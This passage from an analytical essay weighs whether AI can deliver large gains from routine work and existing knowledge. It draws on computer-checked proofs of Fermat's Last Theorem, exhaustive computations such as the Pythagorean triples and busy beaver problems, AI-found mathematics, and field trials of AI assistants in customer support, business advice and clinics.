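Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has a five-year, £1 million grant to computer-check a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He wrote on Xena that Anthropic's work "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically. He was already 99.9 percent sure the theorem's proof was right, but he was impressed by the prospect of checking modern research as it appears, including papers that assume results "known to the experts" without proving them. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts the cost of 6 billion tokens at about $300,000, based on Anthropic's list price for a similar model. That is far less than Buzzard's grant, though the grant also pays for other work, including a guide to the modern proof for human readers.

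Such checking is likely to matter more as AI writes more mathematics. Three of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October 2026 have since been retracted over a sign error, and none of the three had computer-checked proofs (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). But a check covers only what the code states. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all.

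The agents proved the intended theorem only if its definitions are right, so someone still has to check them. Axiom's version of the classification uses about 5,600 lines to define the groups on the list, and Buzzard knew of no person who had carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. He thinks the best evidence so far that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, because a badly misstated classification would probably be false.

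A valid computer-checked proof doesn't automatically show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system can change an argument while translating it, and that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the written proof. In the classification, for example, the computer-checked proof is valid, but part of the published argument was wrong.

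Human review remains slow. The Next Web reports that Mathlib, which has around 3,000 open proposals for additions, doesn't currently accept reviews by AI, so none of the 13 million lines about Fermat's Last Theorem can enter it as they stand. Some fields can't benefit yet because Lean still lacks the building blocks for many areas of mathematics, according to a member of the company Math, Inc. quoted in Scientific American. AI agents could write those too, but choosing good definitions takes more judgment than proving a statement someone else has written.

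### Comparing the cases

| Effort | How the work divided | How people caught mistakes | New methods it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Prony's tables | Short runs of additions | Checks against values computed separately | Little beyond the organization of the work |
| Harvard catalogue | Plates and individual stars | Comparison across plates | Photography through a prism, a useful set of types |
| Human genome | Mapped fragments of DNA | Overlapping, repeated readings | Automated sequencers, assembly software |
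| Galaxy Zoo | Single pictures | Many votes per galaxy, mirror images | A public website, corrections for bias |
| Computer-checked proofs | A graph of statements | Lean, plus checks of the statements | Shared planning tools, a repaired argument |

In each of these projects, a small group decided how the pieces would fit together before most of the work began. De Prony had around a dozen mathematicians and skilled calculators prepare the work for 60 to 80 people who did the sums. AI copies can do the sums with very little effort, so preparing the work becomes a larger share of the total effort. Checking also has to take much less effort than redoing the work, and it has to catch errors that many workers share. Comparing overlapping DNA readings comes fairly close to the kind of check that Lean provides for proofs.

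The size of the results had little to do with the amount of labor. De Prony's and Pickering's staffs were about the same size, but almost nobody needed the French tables, while other astronomers needed Harvard's catalogue for problems its makers hadn't foreseen. This supports a weaker form of premise 3: routine work on a huge scale can produce very large results if it creates something many other researchers can use. But in DNA sequencing, the most dramatic case, most of the gain came from new inventions.

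These cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the successes. In 1887 astronomers from many countries agreed to photograph the entire sky and measure the positions of millions of stars. About 20 observatories took part, and the last volume of the catalogue appeared in 1964. Some historians think the project kept European observatories busy with measurement while American ones, including Harvard, moved ahead in studying what stars are made of. The catalogue eventually proved valuable in 2000, when astronomers compared its positions with those from the Hipparcos satellite to work out how some 2.5 million stars had moved. Faster measurement in the 1890s would have saved the observatories decades of work, but the stars would still have taken most of a century to move far enough for this comparison.

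## Exhaustive computation with results no one expected

Faster measurement couldn't have sped up the sky survey much, because the stars needed time to move. A calculation with fully specified rules doesn't involve that kind of wait. The rules already determine the answer, so once someone has a procedure that finishes in a reasonable time, only the labor of running it remains. Some of these calculations have produced answers that no one expected.

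### Coloring the Pythagorean triples

A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every positive whole number can be colored red or blue so that no triple is all one color. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that this is impossible in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be colored this way, but adding 7,825 makes it impossible. Before this, the longest known coloring reached 7,664, and nobody knew whether there was a limit.

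Heule and colleagues first turned the question into logic. Each number i gets a variable xᵢ, which is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Each triple then gives two conditions. For 5, 12 and 13 they are:

(x₅ or x₁₂ or x₁₃) and (not x₅ or not x₁₂ or not x₁₃)

The left condition rules out three blues, and the right one rules out three reds. The numbers up to 7,825 give 18,944 conditions. Programs called SAT solvers determine whether any choice of true and false meets all the conditions in such a list.

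There are 2^7825 colorings, or about 10^2355, which is too many to try them all. If there were one computer for every atom in the observable universe, and each had checked a trillion trillion colorings a second since the Big Bang, they would have covered about 10^122.

Some simple observations shrink the problem. Of the 7,825 numbers, 1,331 belong to no triple, so their colors don't matter. The number 3 belongs only to the triple 3, 4, 5. Whatever colors 4 and 5 have, some color for 3 will work, so the solver can ignore that triple. Removing it may leave another number with only one triple, which the solver can then ignore too. Repeating this step leaves 3,745 numbers. Swapping red and blue throughout a valid coloring gives another valid coloring, so Heule and colleagues also fixed the color of 2,520, which appears in the most triples. But there are still about 10^1127 ways to color the rest.

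Most of the reduction in work comes from following the consequences of each choice. If 5 and 12 are red, 13 must be blue, and that may force the color of another number. Sometimes a few choices lead to a contradiction, which rules out every coloring that begins with them. The order in which numbers are colored therefore matters a great deal, so the program tried candidates, measured how much each would constrain the rest, and branched on the most informative. It split the problem into a million cases, each fixing the colors of 12 to 49 numbers, and then split those into billions of smaller ones. Another program solved these, recording the reason for each contradiction so that it could avoid similar ones.

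The job took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 processor cores. Deciding how to split the cases took longer (21,900 hours) than solving them (13,200 hours). Heule and colleagues estimated that the job would have taken 300,000 hours with the standard formula for choosing which number to color next. They adjusted the formula by hand for this problem and saved almost nine-tenths of that time.

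The resulting proof fills almost 200 terabytes. Its last step is easy to follow. In every valid coloring of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 share one color, while 625 and 7,800 share the other. But

5180² + 5865² = 7825² = 625² + 7800²

so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. Nobody has a short explanation of why those four numbers must have those colors. Heule and colleagues wrote that proofs from SAT solvers look to a human like "a giant heap of random information". The breaking point is also very abrupt. One coloring they found leaves 1,567 numbers free to be either color, so there are at least 10^471 valid colorings up to 7,824. Adding a single number eliminates all of them.

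### Maps and chess endings

The four color theorem says that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries differ. There are infinitely many maps, so no computer could try them all. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken made the problem finite by showing that every map must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. A computer then spent more than 1,000 hours confirming that none of these arrangements can appear in a smallest map that needs five colors, so no such map exists.

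Mathematicians had mostly expected this answer for a century, but how the proof worked was a surprise. Appel and Haken later recalled that their program started combining the tricks they had given it, and that the combinations were cleverer than those they would have tried themselves.

Chess endgame tables produced surprising results with a simple method. A program lists every position with a given set of pieces, marks the checkmates and works backward. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. The program needs the rules of chess but no advice on how to play well.

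Since the nineteenth century, chess books had taught that a king and knight could often hold out against a king and two bishops. In the 1980s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs computed a table of every position with these pieces and found that the bishops nearly always win, though it can take 66 moves. Tables computed in Moscow in 2012 include a seven-piece position that is a forced win in 549 moves. Even grandmasters can't explain the purpose of most of those moves. Under the usual rules, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so experts had rarely had reason to imagine wins this long.

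These solutions were fully unanticipated, since people knew the goal but nobody foresaw how to win. The procedure that found them was entirely routine by then.

### The fifth busy beaver number

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that a two-symbol machine with n internal states can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape. The winner of a 1983 contest for five-state machines stopped after 134,467 steps. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that stops after 47,176,870 steps. A year later, Allen Brady, who had worked out S(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum.

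Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, describe the proof, which an online collaboration completed in 2024. The table for an n-state machine has 2n entries. An entry gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state, or else tells the machine to stop, so there are 4n + 1 options for each. The number of machines is therefore

(4n + 1)^(2n)

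which is about 16.7 trillion for five states. Most of them differ only in ways that don't matter, such as rules the machine never uses. The collaboration avoided these by filling in an entry only when a running machine first needed it, which left 181,385,789 machines.

Any five-state machine that stops does so soon enough for a modern computer to simulate every step. The hard part is proving that the others never stop, because no single procedure can do this for every machine. Volunteers wrote programs called deciders, each for a large family of machines. A typical decider looks for a set of situations that includes the starting one but no stopping ones, and that the machine can never leave. Blanchard and colleagues write that "all the craft" lies in making deciders that settle many machines in a reasonable time. An improved version of a technique from a 2003 program by Georgi Georgiev settled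 over 99.87 percent of the machines that don't simply loop.

No decider could classify thirteen of the machines, so each needed its own proof. One of them falls into a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) is entirely about another, which no one had previously managed to classify. The computer-checked version of Xu's argument is almost 7,000 lines long. A computer did nearly all of the checking, but the project as a whole was far from routine labor. Hundreds of people took part over two years, mostly to find better ways to rule machines out.

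### How quickly scale runs out

The solver reached 7,825 in the Pythagorean triples problem because it didn't have to look at most colorings. If it had tried them one by one, at a billion a second on each core, its 35,000 hours of processor time would have been enough only for the numbers up to 56. A million times as much computing power would have raised that to 76.

This limit is stricter than Amdahl's law. Copies can check colorings in parallel with almost no coordination, but each extra number doubles the work, so a million times as many copies would add only 20 numbers. Chess tables grow even faster, because each additional piece multiplies the number of positions by roughly a hundred. The complete seven-piece tables cover about 400 trillion positions, while the full game has roughly 10⁴⁴.

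Going from five states to six multiplies the number of Turing machines by about 3,600, which would be manageable. But the longest-running six-state machine known takes far too many steps for any computer to simulate, and deciding whether some others ever stop seems to require solving hard open problems in mathematics. Researchers have built a 25-state machine that stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so working out S(25) requires settling that nearly 300-year-old conjecture. The value of S(748) can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, if those axioms are consistent.

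A good pruning idea can sometimes work on many problems. Heule and colleagues adapted part of their splitting formula from work on random logic problems, and hoped to develop formulas that suit new problems without manual tuning. If that works, one idea could make it routine to solve other problems of the same kind. But the approach may stop working as the problems get larger. Heule and colleagues conjectured that the triples have a breaking point for any number of colors, but thought it conceivable that the proofs grow so quickly with more colors that the general statement can't be proved from the usual axioms.

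### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

AI systems have recently solved problems whose search spaces look far too large to search exhaustively. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to turn one list of complex numbers into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches space near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map is reversible near every point. The conjecture was that another polynomial map could then reverse it everywhere.

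In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A patient reader can check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) produced a computer-checked verification in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. It is dated July 20, the day they give for the counterexample's announcement.

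Finding the map is hard. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the determinant of a map like this could have degree 18, so about 1,300 coefficients must all cancel. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so the map's three polynomials have only 360 between them. Tao judged that brute force would be highly unlikely to find such a map. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 maps to try, and this counterexample wouldn't be among them.

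It isn't clear how Claude found the counterexample. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) couldn't tell from the announcement, despite having worked on the conjecture since 1985. An essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, suggests that the AI combined learned intuition with extensive computational search. This is compatible with Tao's judgment, since a search guided by good intuition can skip nearly all candidates. But the intuition would then be doing what the splitting formula did for the Pythagorean triples, and nobody has written that intuition down as a procedure.

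Mathematicians later worked out an explanation using old ideas. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. But if the linear polynomial shares no root with the quadratic, it is still clear which factor was which after a small change to the pair. The multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally. Tao shows that a suitable slice of this construction has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space, although he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why that slice works.

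Van den Essen set out to reach a counterexample with very elementary mathematics. That makes the discovery look more routine than it was, because a path to an example is much easier to find once the example is known. Progress after the announcement was fast. Gao (2026) reports in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that someone had an infinite family of counterexamples within about a day, and that a geometric explanation followed on July 23.

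### How many AI results are counterexamples

In August 2026, it seemed plausible that AI was mainly good at searching through candidates very quickly, because its successes in mathematics appeared to be mostly counterexamples. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, observed that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved were settled by counterexamples, though it could also prove difficult statements.

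The larger set of later results doesn't fit this picture. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by early December, AI systems and people with heavy AI assistance had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. OpenAI's October release alone covered 372 problems, including 90 that AI systems rank among the top 500 in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that most of the results in that release were general proofs and only 78, or 21 percent, were counterexamples.

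This share depends on what counts as a counterexample. Gowers cites Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Logically, the theorem refutes the claim that there are infinitely many exceptions, but nobody would call it a counterexample. A system can also find proofs by search, trying one known technique after another. So the share is good evidence against the idea that AI mostly searches for counterexamples, but it doesn't show how much of the work was routine.

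Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. A search of that length can't cover much of a large space unless it is well directed. The model had been given about 4,000 problems, and most attempts failed. Many other announcements don't include the number of problems attempted. *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes a lecture in which Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not".

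### Whether surprise counts as novelty

A known method can produce an unexpected result, so such a result doesn't by itself count against the claim that AI could do great things without new ideas. The seven-piece chess tables, for example, contain startling results but were computed with a method that was decades old. Conversely, most mathematicians expected the four color theorem to be true, but proving it took a new method.

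The Pythagorean triples project was only partly routine. Once Heule and colleagues had tuned their solver, running it was routine, yet it gave them an answer they hadn't known, 7,825. But the tuning was part of the project, and without it the job would have taken more than eight times as long. Posing Graham's question wasn't routine either, because somebody had to think it worth asking.

One result from OpenAI's October release is harder to classify. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Previously, nobody had been able to rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann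 hypothesis. (Alpöge proved the full hypothesis with Claude models in November.) Yet the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and Leech and colleagues quote a verdict that its originality was "nothing much". The proof does introduce a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. If specialists in both methods didn't know how to combine them, the proof needed a new method, even if its parts were familiar.

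Limiting AI to known methods gives little assurance of safety, because a known method can still produce unexpected results. Chess players knew exactly how endgame tables worked and still couldn't predict the moves. The tables are harmless because the rules of chess limit them to legal moves, so even the strangest win affects only the game.

Exhaustive search also has practical uses where people can write down all the rules. Engineers use SAT solvers to verify computer hardware, for example. Biologists have no complete set of rules for predicting whether a drug will work in a patient. A computer can search millions of candidate molecules, but it can only rank them with an imperfect model, and somebody then has to test the best ones in a laboratory.

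## Spreading existing best practice

In many fields the best performers do far better than the average at the same job. Bringing everyone else up to their standard would take no new ideas, so it is the purest case of gains from existing knowledge. For example, other clinics only have to adopt a treatment that already works in one clinic, whereas a newly designed molecule needs laboratory testing, however good the search that found it.

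### How large the gain can be

The best-practice frontier is the highest performance that some person or organization already achieves with known methods. If everyone reached it, average performance would equal frontier performance, so

largest possible gain = frontier performance / average performance

Suppose five factories with equally large workforces make 100, 70, 50, 40 and 40 shirts per worker each week. The average is 60, so copying the best factory can multiply total output by at most 100/60, or about 1.67. If each of the other factories closes half of its gap with the best, the average rises to 80 and output is multiplied by about 1.33. Copying the best can multiply output by ten only where the average is a tenth of the best or less.

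This ceiling is often too high, because the top factory may have newer machines, easier orders or a lucky year. It can also be too low, because one factory may be best at maintenance and another at controlling stock, and a factory that matched each at its strength would beat both. The apparent size of the gain also depends on the measure. If the best hospital treats 98 percent of cases correctly and the average hospital 90 percent, matching the best would raise correct treatments by only 9 percent but eliminate four-fifths of the errors.

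### Gaps between firms

Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2016), economists at the OECD, compared the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry with the rest. Between 2001 and 2013, output per hour grew by 2.8 percent a year at the leading manufacturers and by about 0.6 percent at the others. At those rates, the gap widens by about 30 percent in 12 years. In a later version, Andrews and colleagues found that differences in capital and in markups (how far prices exceed costs) didn't explain the divergence.

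The divergence may be partly due to know-how now spreading more slowly from the leaders to everyone else. If so, the amount of useful copying to do is growing. But the divergence was strongest in information and communication services, where a few firms often take most of the market. A leading online platform is productive partly because it has most of the users, and its rivals can't all copy that. *The Best versus the Rest* also reports much wider gaps in industries where governments had done least to encourage competition. Lagging firms there may have had little reason to improve.

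A country can also have low productivity because its resources are in the wrong firms. For example, an excellent weaver who can't get a loan might own two looms, while a bad weaver with a friend at the bank owns twenty. Moving some looms to the better weaver would raise output, even if neither weaver learned anything. Economists call this misallocation, and teaching better practices doesn't directly fix it.

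Hsieh and Klenow (2009), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, estimated how much productivity is lost when capital and labor are poorly distributed among plants. They compared what an extra unit of capital or labor would earn in different plants in the same industry. Large differences suggest that moving resources to the plants where they earn more would raise output. According to Hsieh's *Sources of Productivity Growth* (2014), plants at the 90th percentile in the United States earned about twice as much from extra resources as plants at the 10th. The ratio was 6.5 in China and 8 in India. Hsieh and Klenow calculated that reducing the differences to the American level would raise manufacturing productivity by 30 to 50 percent in China and 40 to 60 percent in India. Some of the measured differences are probably errors in the data, so the true gains may be smaller.

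These estimates also help to show how much better practice could raise output. In figures that Klenow (2022) presented for the 1990s, American manufacturers got 2.3 times as much output as Chinese ones from the same capital and labor, and 2.6 times as much as Indian ones. Misallocation accounted for a factor of 1.5 in China and 1.4 in India. The factors multiply, so everything else accounted for about 1.5 in China (2.3/1.5) and 1.9 in India (2.6/1.4). Without adding or moving machines, bringing every Indian plant up to the standard of the average American one would therefore have multiplied output by about 1.9. Reaching the standard of the best American plants would have raised it more.

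### A management trial in India

In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues tested whether better practice raises productivity. They worked with 17 Indian firms that wove cotton fabric and averaged 270 employees. Consultants assessed each plant against 38 standard practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines before they break and tracking stock. They then spent four months helping managers at randomly chosen plants adopt the practices, free of charge.

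Productivity at these plants rose by 17 percent in the first year, compared with the control plants, and within three years the firms had opened more plants. The estimate is imprecise because the study covered so few firms, and an earlier version of the paper put it at 11 percent. On a logarithmic scale, 17 percent is about a quarter of the gap between Indian and American manufacturing that misallocation does not explain. One industry is limited evidence for that comparison, but the gain is large for a few months of advice about methods that were common elsewhere.

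Bloom and colleagues concluded that the firms hadn't done this already mainly because they lacked information. Owners hadn't heard of some practices and doubted that others would be profitable. The badly managed firms survived competition because limits on managers' time kept the better ones from expanding. So poor practice and misallocation are connected, and a tool that saved managers' time might reduce both.

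Researchers went back in 2017. *Do Management Interventions Last?* reports that the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still well ahead of the control plants. A World Bank blog post on the follow-up puts the long-run gain in output per worker at 35 percent. Plants tended to keep practices with immediate benefits, such as recording defects and getting rid of old stock. They dropped some that needed daily attention, such as updating displays and holding certain meetings. Managers often blamed the dropped practices on staff turnover and directors' lack of time.

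Many practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. This suggests that even profitable methods can stay inside one company for nine years if nobody's job is to pass them on, which is encouraging for the idea that AI could help by spreading knowledge.

### The surgical checklist

Surgery is a less encouraging case. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for operating teams, with steps such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. Surgeons already knew they should do these things. In a study of eight hospitals around the world, the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and the complication rate from 11 to 7 percent after teams began using the checklist.

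A much larger study, of more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in Ontario, found little change after the hospitals adopted the checklist. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, and neither change was statistically significant.

The first study had no control group, so other improvements may have contributed to its result. Ontario's death rate was also lower at the start than the eight hospitals' rate was at the end, which left less room for improvement. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist almost every time, but a team can tick every box without doing the checks. In a Norwegian trial that introduced the checklist to surgical teams in random order, complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. The checklist probably helps teams that use it properly, but getting them to do so is harder than sending them the list.

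### AI tools for customer support

The Indian plants needed consultants on site for months. AI can pass on knowledge far more cheaply, and the best-known evidence that this works comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents at a company that sells business software. The company gradually introduced an assistant, based on the early large language model GPT-3, that suggested replies during chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. The least skilled and least experienced resolved 30 percent more, and agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it.

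The assistant seems to have spread the habits of the best agents. Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones, and the agents who followed its suggestions most closely improved most. Agents also learned from using it, since they still performed better than they had before when the software was down. The gains were largest on moderately rare problems, where a typical agent had little experience but the system's training data included enough examples.

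The strongest agents gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly, roughly as one would expect from a tool that mostly teaches others to work like them. But they increasingly followed its suggestions, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that later versions will have fewer original answers to learn from. If that happens, using AI to spread best practice could make it improve more slowly.

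A larger trial, at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, had more mixed results. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2.56 million chats by 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job. In early 2024, Alibaba gave a random half of them an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Agents with access identified the customer's problem 8.2 percent faster, but whole chats were only 1.1 percent shorter. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days (38 percent did).

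Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules on what agents could offer customers hadn't changed. A faster diagnosis doesn't get a customer a refund if the agent has no authority to approve one.

The weakest fifth of agents gained 0.81 points on the five-point rating scale, while the top fifth lost 0.28 and had slightly more customers return. The top agents used the assistant least, so they probably weren't relying on it too much. They seem to have spent more time away from each chat, handling others. These effects are surprisingly large for a tool that only helped with the opening of a chat. Some of the pattern may be a statistical artifact, because agents with unusually low ratings one month tend to do better the next month anyway, and those with unusually high ratings tend to do worse.

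### Business advice in Kenya

In customer support, AI mostly helped the weakest workers, but in a trial with small businesses in Kenya, it widened the gap between high and low performers. Columbia Business School's *AI widening gap between high and low performers* describes how researchers recruited 640 entrepreneurs with businesses such as farms, restaurants and clothing shops. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4 for advice over WhatsApp, and the other half received ordinary training guides.

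*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that an AI assistant had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with it, while those that had been doing well may have done over 15 percent better.

Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they used it differently. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, everyone received some generic suggestions, such as lowering prices or advertising more, and others that suited their business. The weaker entrepreneurs more often acted on the generic ones, which cut into their margins.

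A support agent gets one suggestion about one problem, usually one that colleagues have solved many times, and finds out within minutes whether it worked. An entrepreneur has to choose among many plausible suggestions and may wait months for a result that could have other causes. A newer model would probably give better advice than GPT-4 did in 2023, and might start with more questions about the business, but it would still need facts that only the owner knows. The assistant cost only a few dollars per person, so even a modest benefit would justify the expense if the harm to weaker businesses could be avoided.

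### Decision support in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested whether AI can improve the quality of medical care. Clinical officers, who have about three years of training, see most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the officer's notes as they are written and shows a red alert if it finds a serious problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study that Penda ran with OpenAI, compares 39,849 visits with and without the tool. It reports 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors with the tool. Afterward, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

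*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later randomized trial at the same clinics, examined patients' health more closely. It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analyzed 9,347 patients. Independent experts again preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of their patients, compared with 2.0 percent of the other officers' patients. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

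This is largely because there was little room for improvement. When 98 percent of patients recover or at least avoid treatment failure, perfect care can help at most 2 in 100 by this measure. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Penda's care was also better than usual to begin with. Korom and colleagues report that in 2019 and 2020, before Penda used language models, simple decision trees and other efforts to improve quality raised its compliance with national guidelines from 40 to over 90 percent within a year. A clinic starting at 40 percent would have much more to gain from AI, but it might not have the electronic records that AI Consult depends on.

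Officers also often followed good advice only partly or not at all. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent of them to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of these cases and partly in another 57 percent. The experts considered the officers' decision on whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72 percent of cases. The tool cost four cents per patient, so money wasn't the obstacle.

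### Why good practice stays unused

These trials support a common objection to the optimists, that people often don't use knowledge they already have. Mehmood (2024) surveyed very small businesses whose owners had about 11 years of schooling. Almost 80 percent didn't advertise and almost 70 percent kept no records. It's hard to believe that so many had never heard of bookkeeping. Some may have been too busy, and others may have judged, perhaps correctly, that it wasn't worth the trouble for a small stall. IFC's *Upgrading Businesses for More and Modern Jobs* (2025) finds that conventional programs help such businesses survive but create few jobs, and that training in personal initiative has shown more promise. That training works on motivation at least as much as on knowledge.

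Best practice also depends on the setting. A treatment plan that suits a hospital in Boston may call for a test that a clinic in rural Kenya can't run. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI increases the risk of such mismatches, because most models come from a few countries and learn mainly from a few languages. Penda dealt with this by writing local guidelines into its tool's instructions. AI can do much of this routine work too, but someone has to know how local conditions differ.

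Optimists can answer part of this objection by pointing out that most of these tools only advised people, who could ignore the advice. If an AI system does the bookkeeping itself, the owner doesn't have to learn it. Some of the practices the Indian plants dropped needed daily attention, and software can repeat them every day. This reduces the problem of effort but does less to solve the problems of trust and incentives. An owner who avoids tax by keeping no records won't want an AI system to keep them, and a manager who gains nothing from better results has little reason to install one.

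### A one-time gain that could still be very large

Even fully spreading best practice would raise the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate. Suppose that it doubles a country's output over 20 years. Annual growth is then about 3.5 percentage points higher, but only until the country reaches the frontier. After that, the country can grow only as fast as the frontier moves, unless AI also adds to growth by automating labor in general.

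Average income per person in the United States is about 3.5 times the world average, after adjusting for prices. By a rough calculation, if every country caught up within 20 years, world growth would be about 6.5 percentage points higher during that time. Growth would then be roughly triple its usual rate of around 3 percent, well short of the tenfold increase in the strong version of the claim. Even this estimate is generous, because much of the income gap comes from roads, machines, schools and government.

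For a poor country, though, adopting existing best practice could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution. South Korea's income per person has risen more than twentyfold since 1960, and for much of that time its firms were mostly adopting methods that already existed elsewhere. That growth also required enormous investment in factories and education, which better advice alone couldn't have supplied.

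The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) suggests that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided governments quickly close gaps in electricity, internet access, skills and the quality of institutions. But if the types of jobs in these countries and their use of AI stay as they are, the bank expects AI to raise productivity far less there than in rich countries.

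## Automating ordinary work across the economy

Catching up with the best firms raises output once, because it gets more from the labor a country already has. AI could also add labor. An economy with ten times as many bookkeepers, support agents and engineers of ordinary skill might grow faster for as long as it could keep adding them. Economists disagree about how much faster, with one argument based on how much the economy spends on labor and the other on the tasks that machines can't yet do.

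### The case for broad automation

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary jobs. They disagreed with the heads of several AI companies, who expect the largest benefits to come through scientific research.

Erdil and Barnett begin with American labor productivity (output per hour), which grew about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of that growth came from capital deepening, as each worker had more equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity (TFP), the growth that more capital and labor don't explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 points of this to research and development (R&D) by private firms, and Erdil and Barnett add about 0.2 for public research. R&D then accounts for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about 20 percent. They attribute much of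 the rest of TFP growth to better management, learning by doing and the spread of know-how.

In the United States, output rises by about 0.6 percent when labor grows by 1 percent. Erdil and Barnett estimate that this figure, labor's output elasticity, is around five times that of R&D.

A simple formula for output shows how more labor could lead to faster growth:

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Here K is capital, L is labor and A is productivity. Doubling labor alone multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, because the extra workers share the same equipment. Doubling both labor and capital doubles output. Today firms can build more equipment but can't build more workers, which limits growth. If AI can do the work, firms can buy labor the way they buy equipment. Suppose $100 of equipment and AI workers produces $50 of output a year, after repairs, and the owners reinvest a fifth of it. Then the stock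 of equipment and AI workers grows by 10 percent a year, and so does output.

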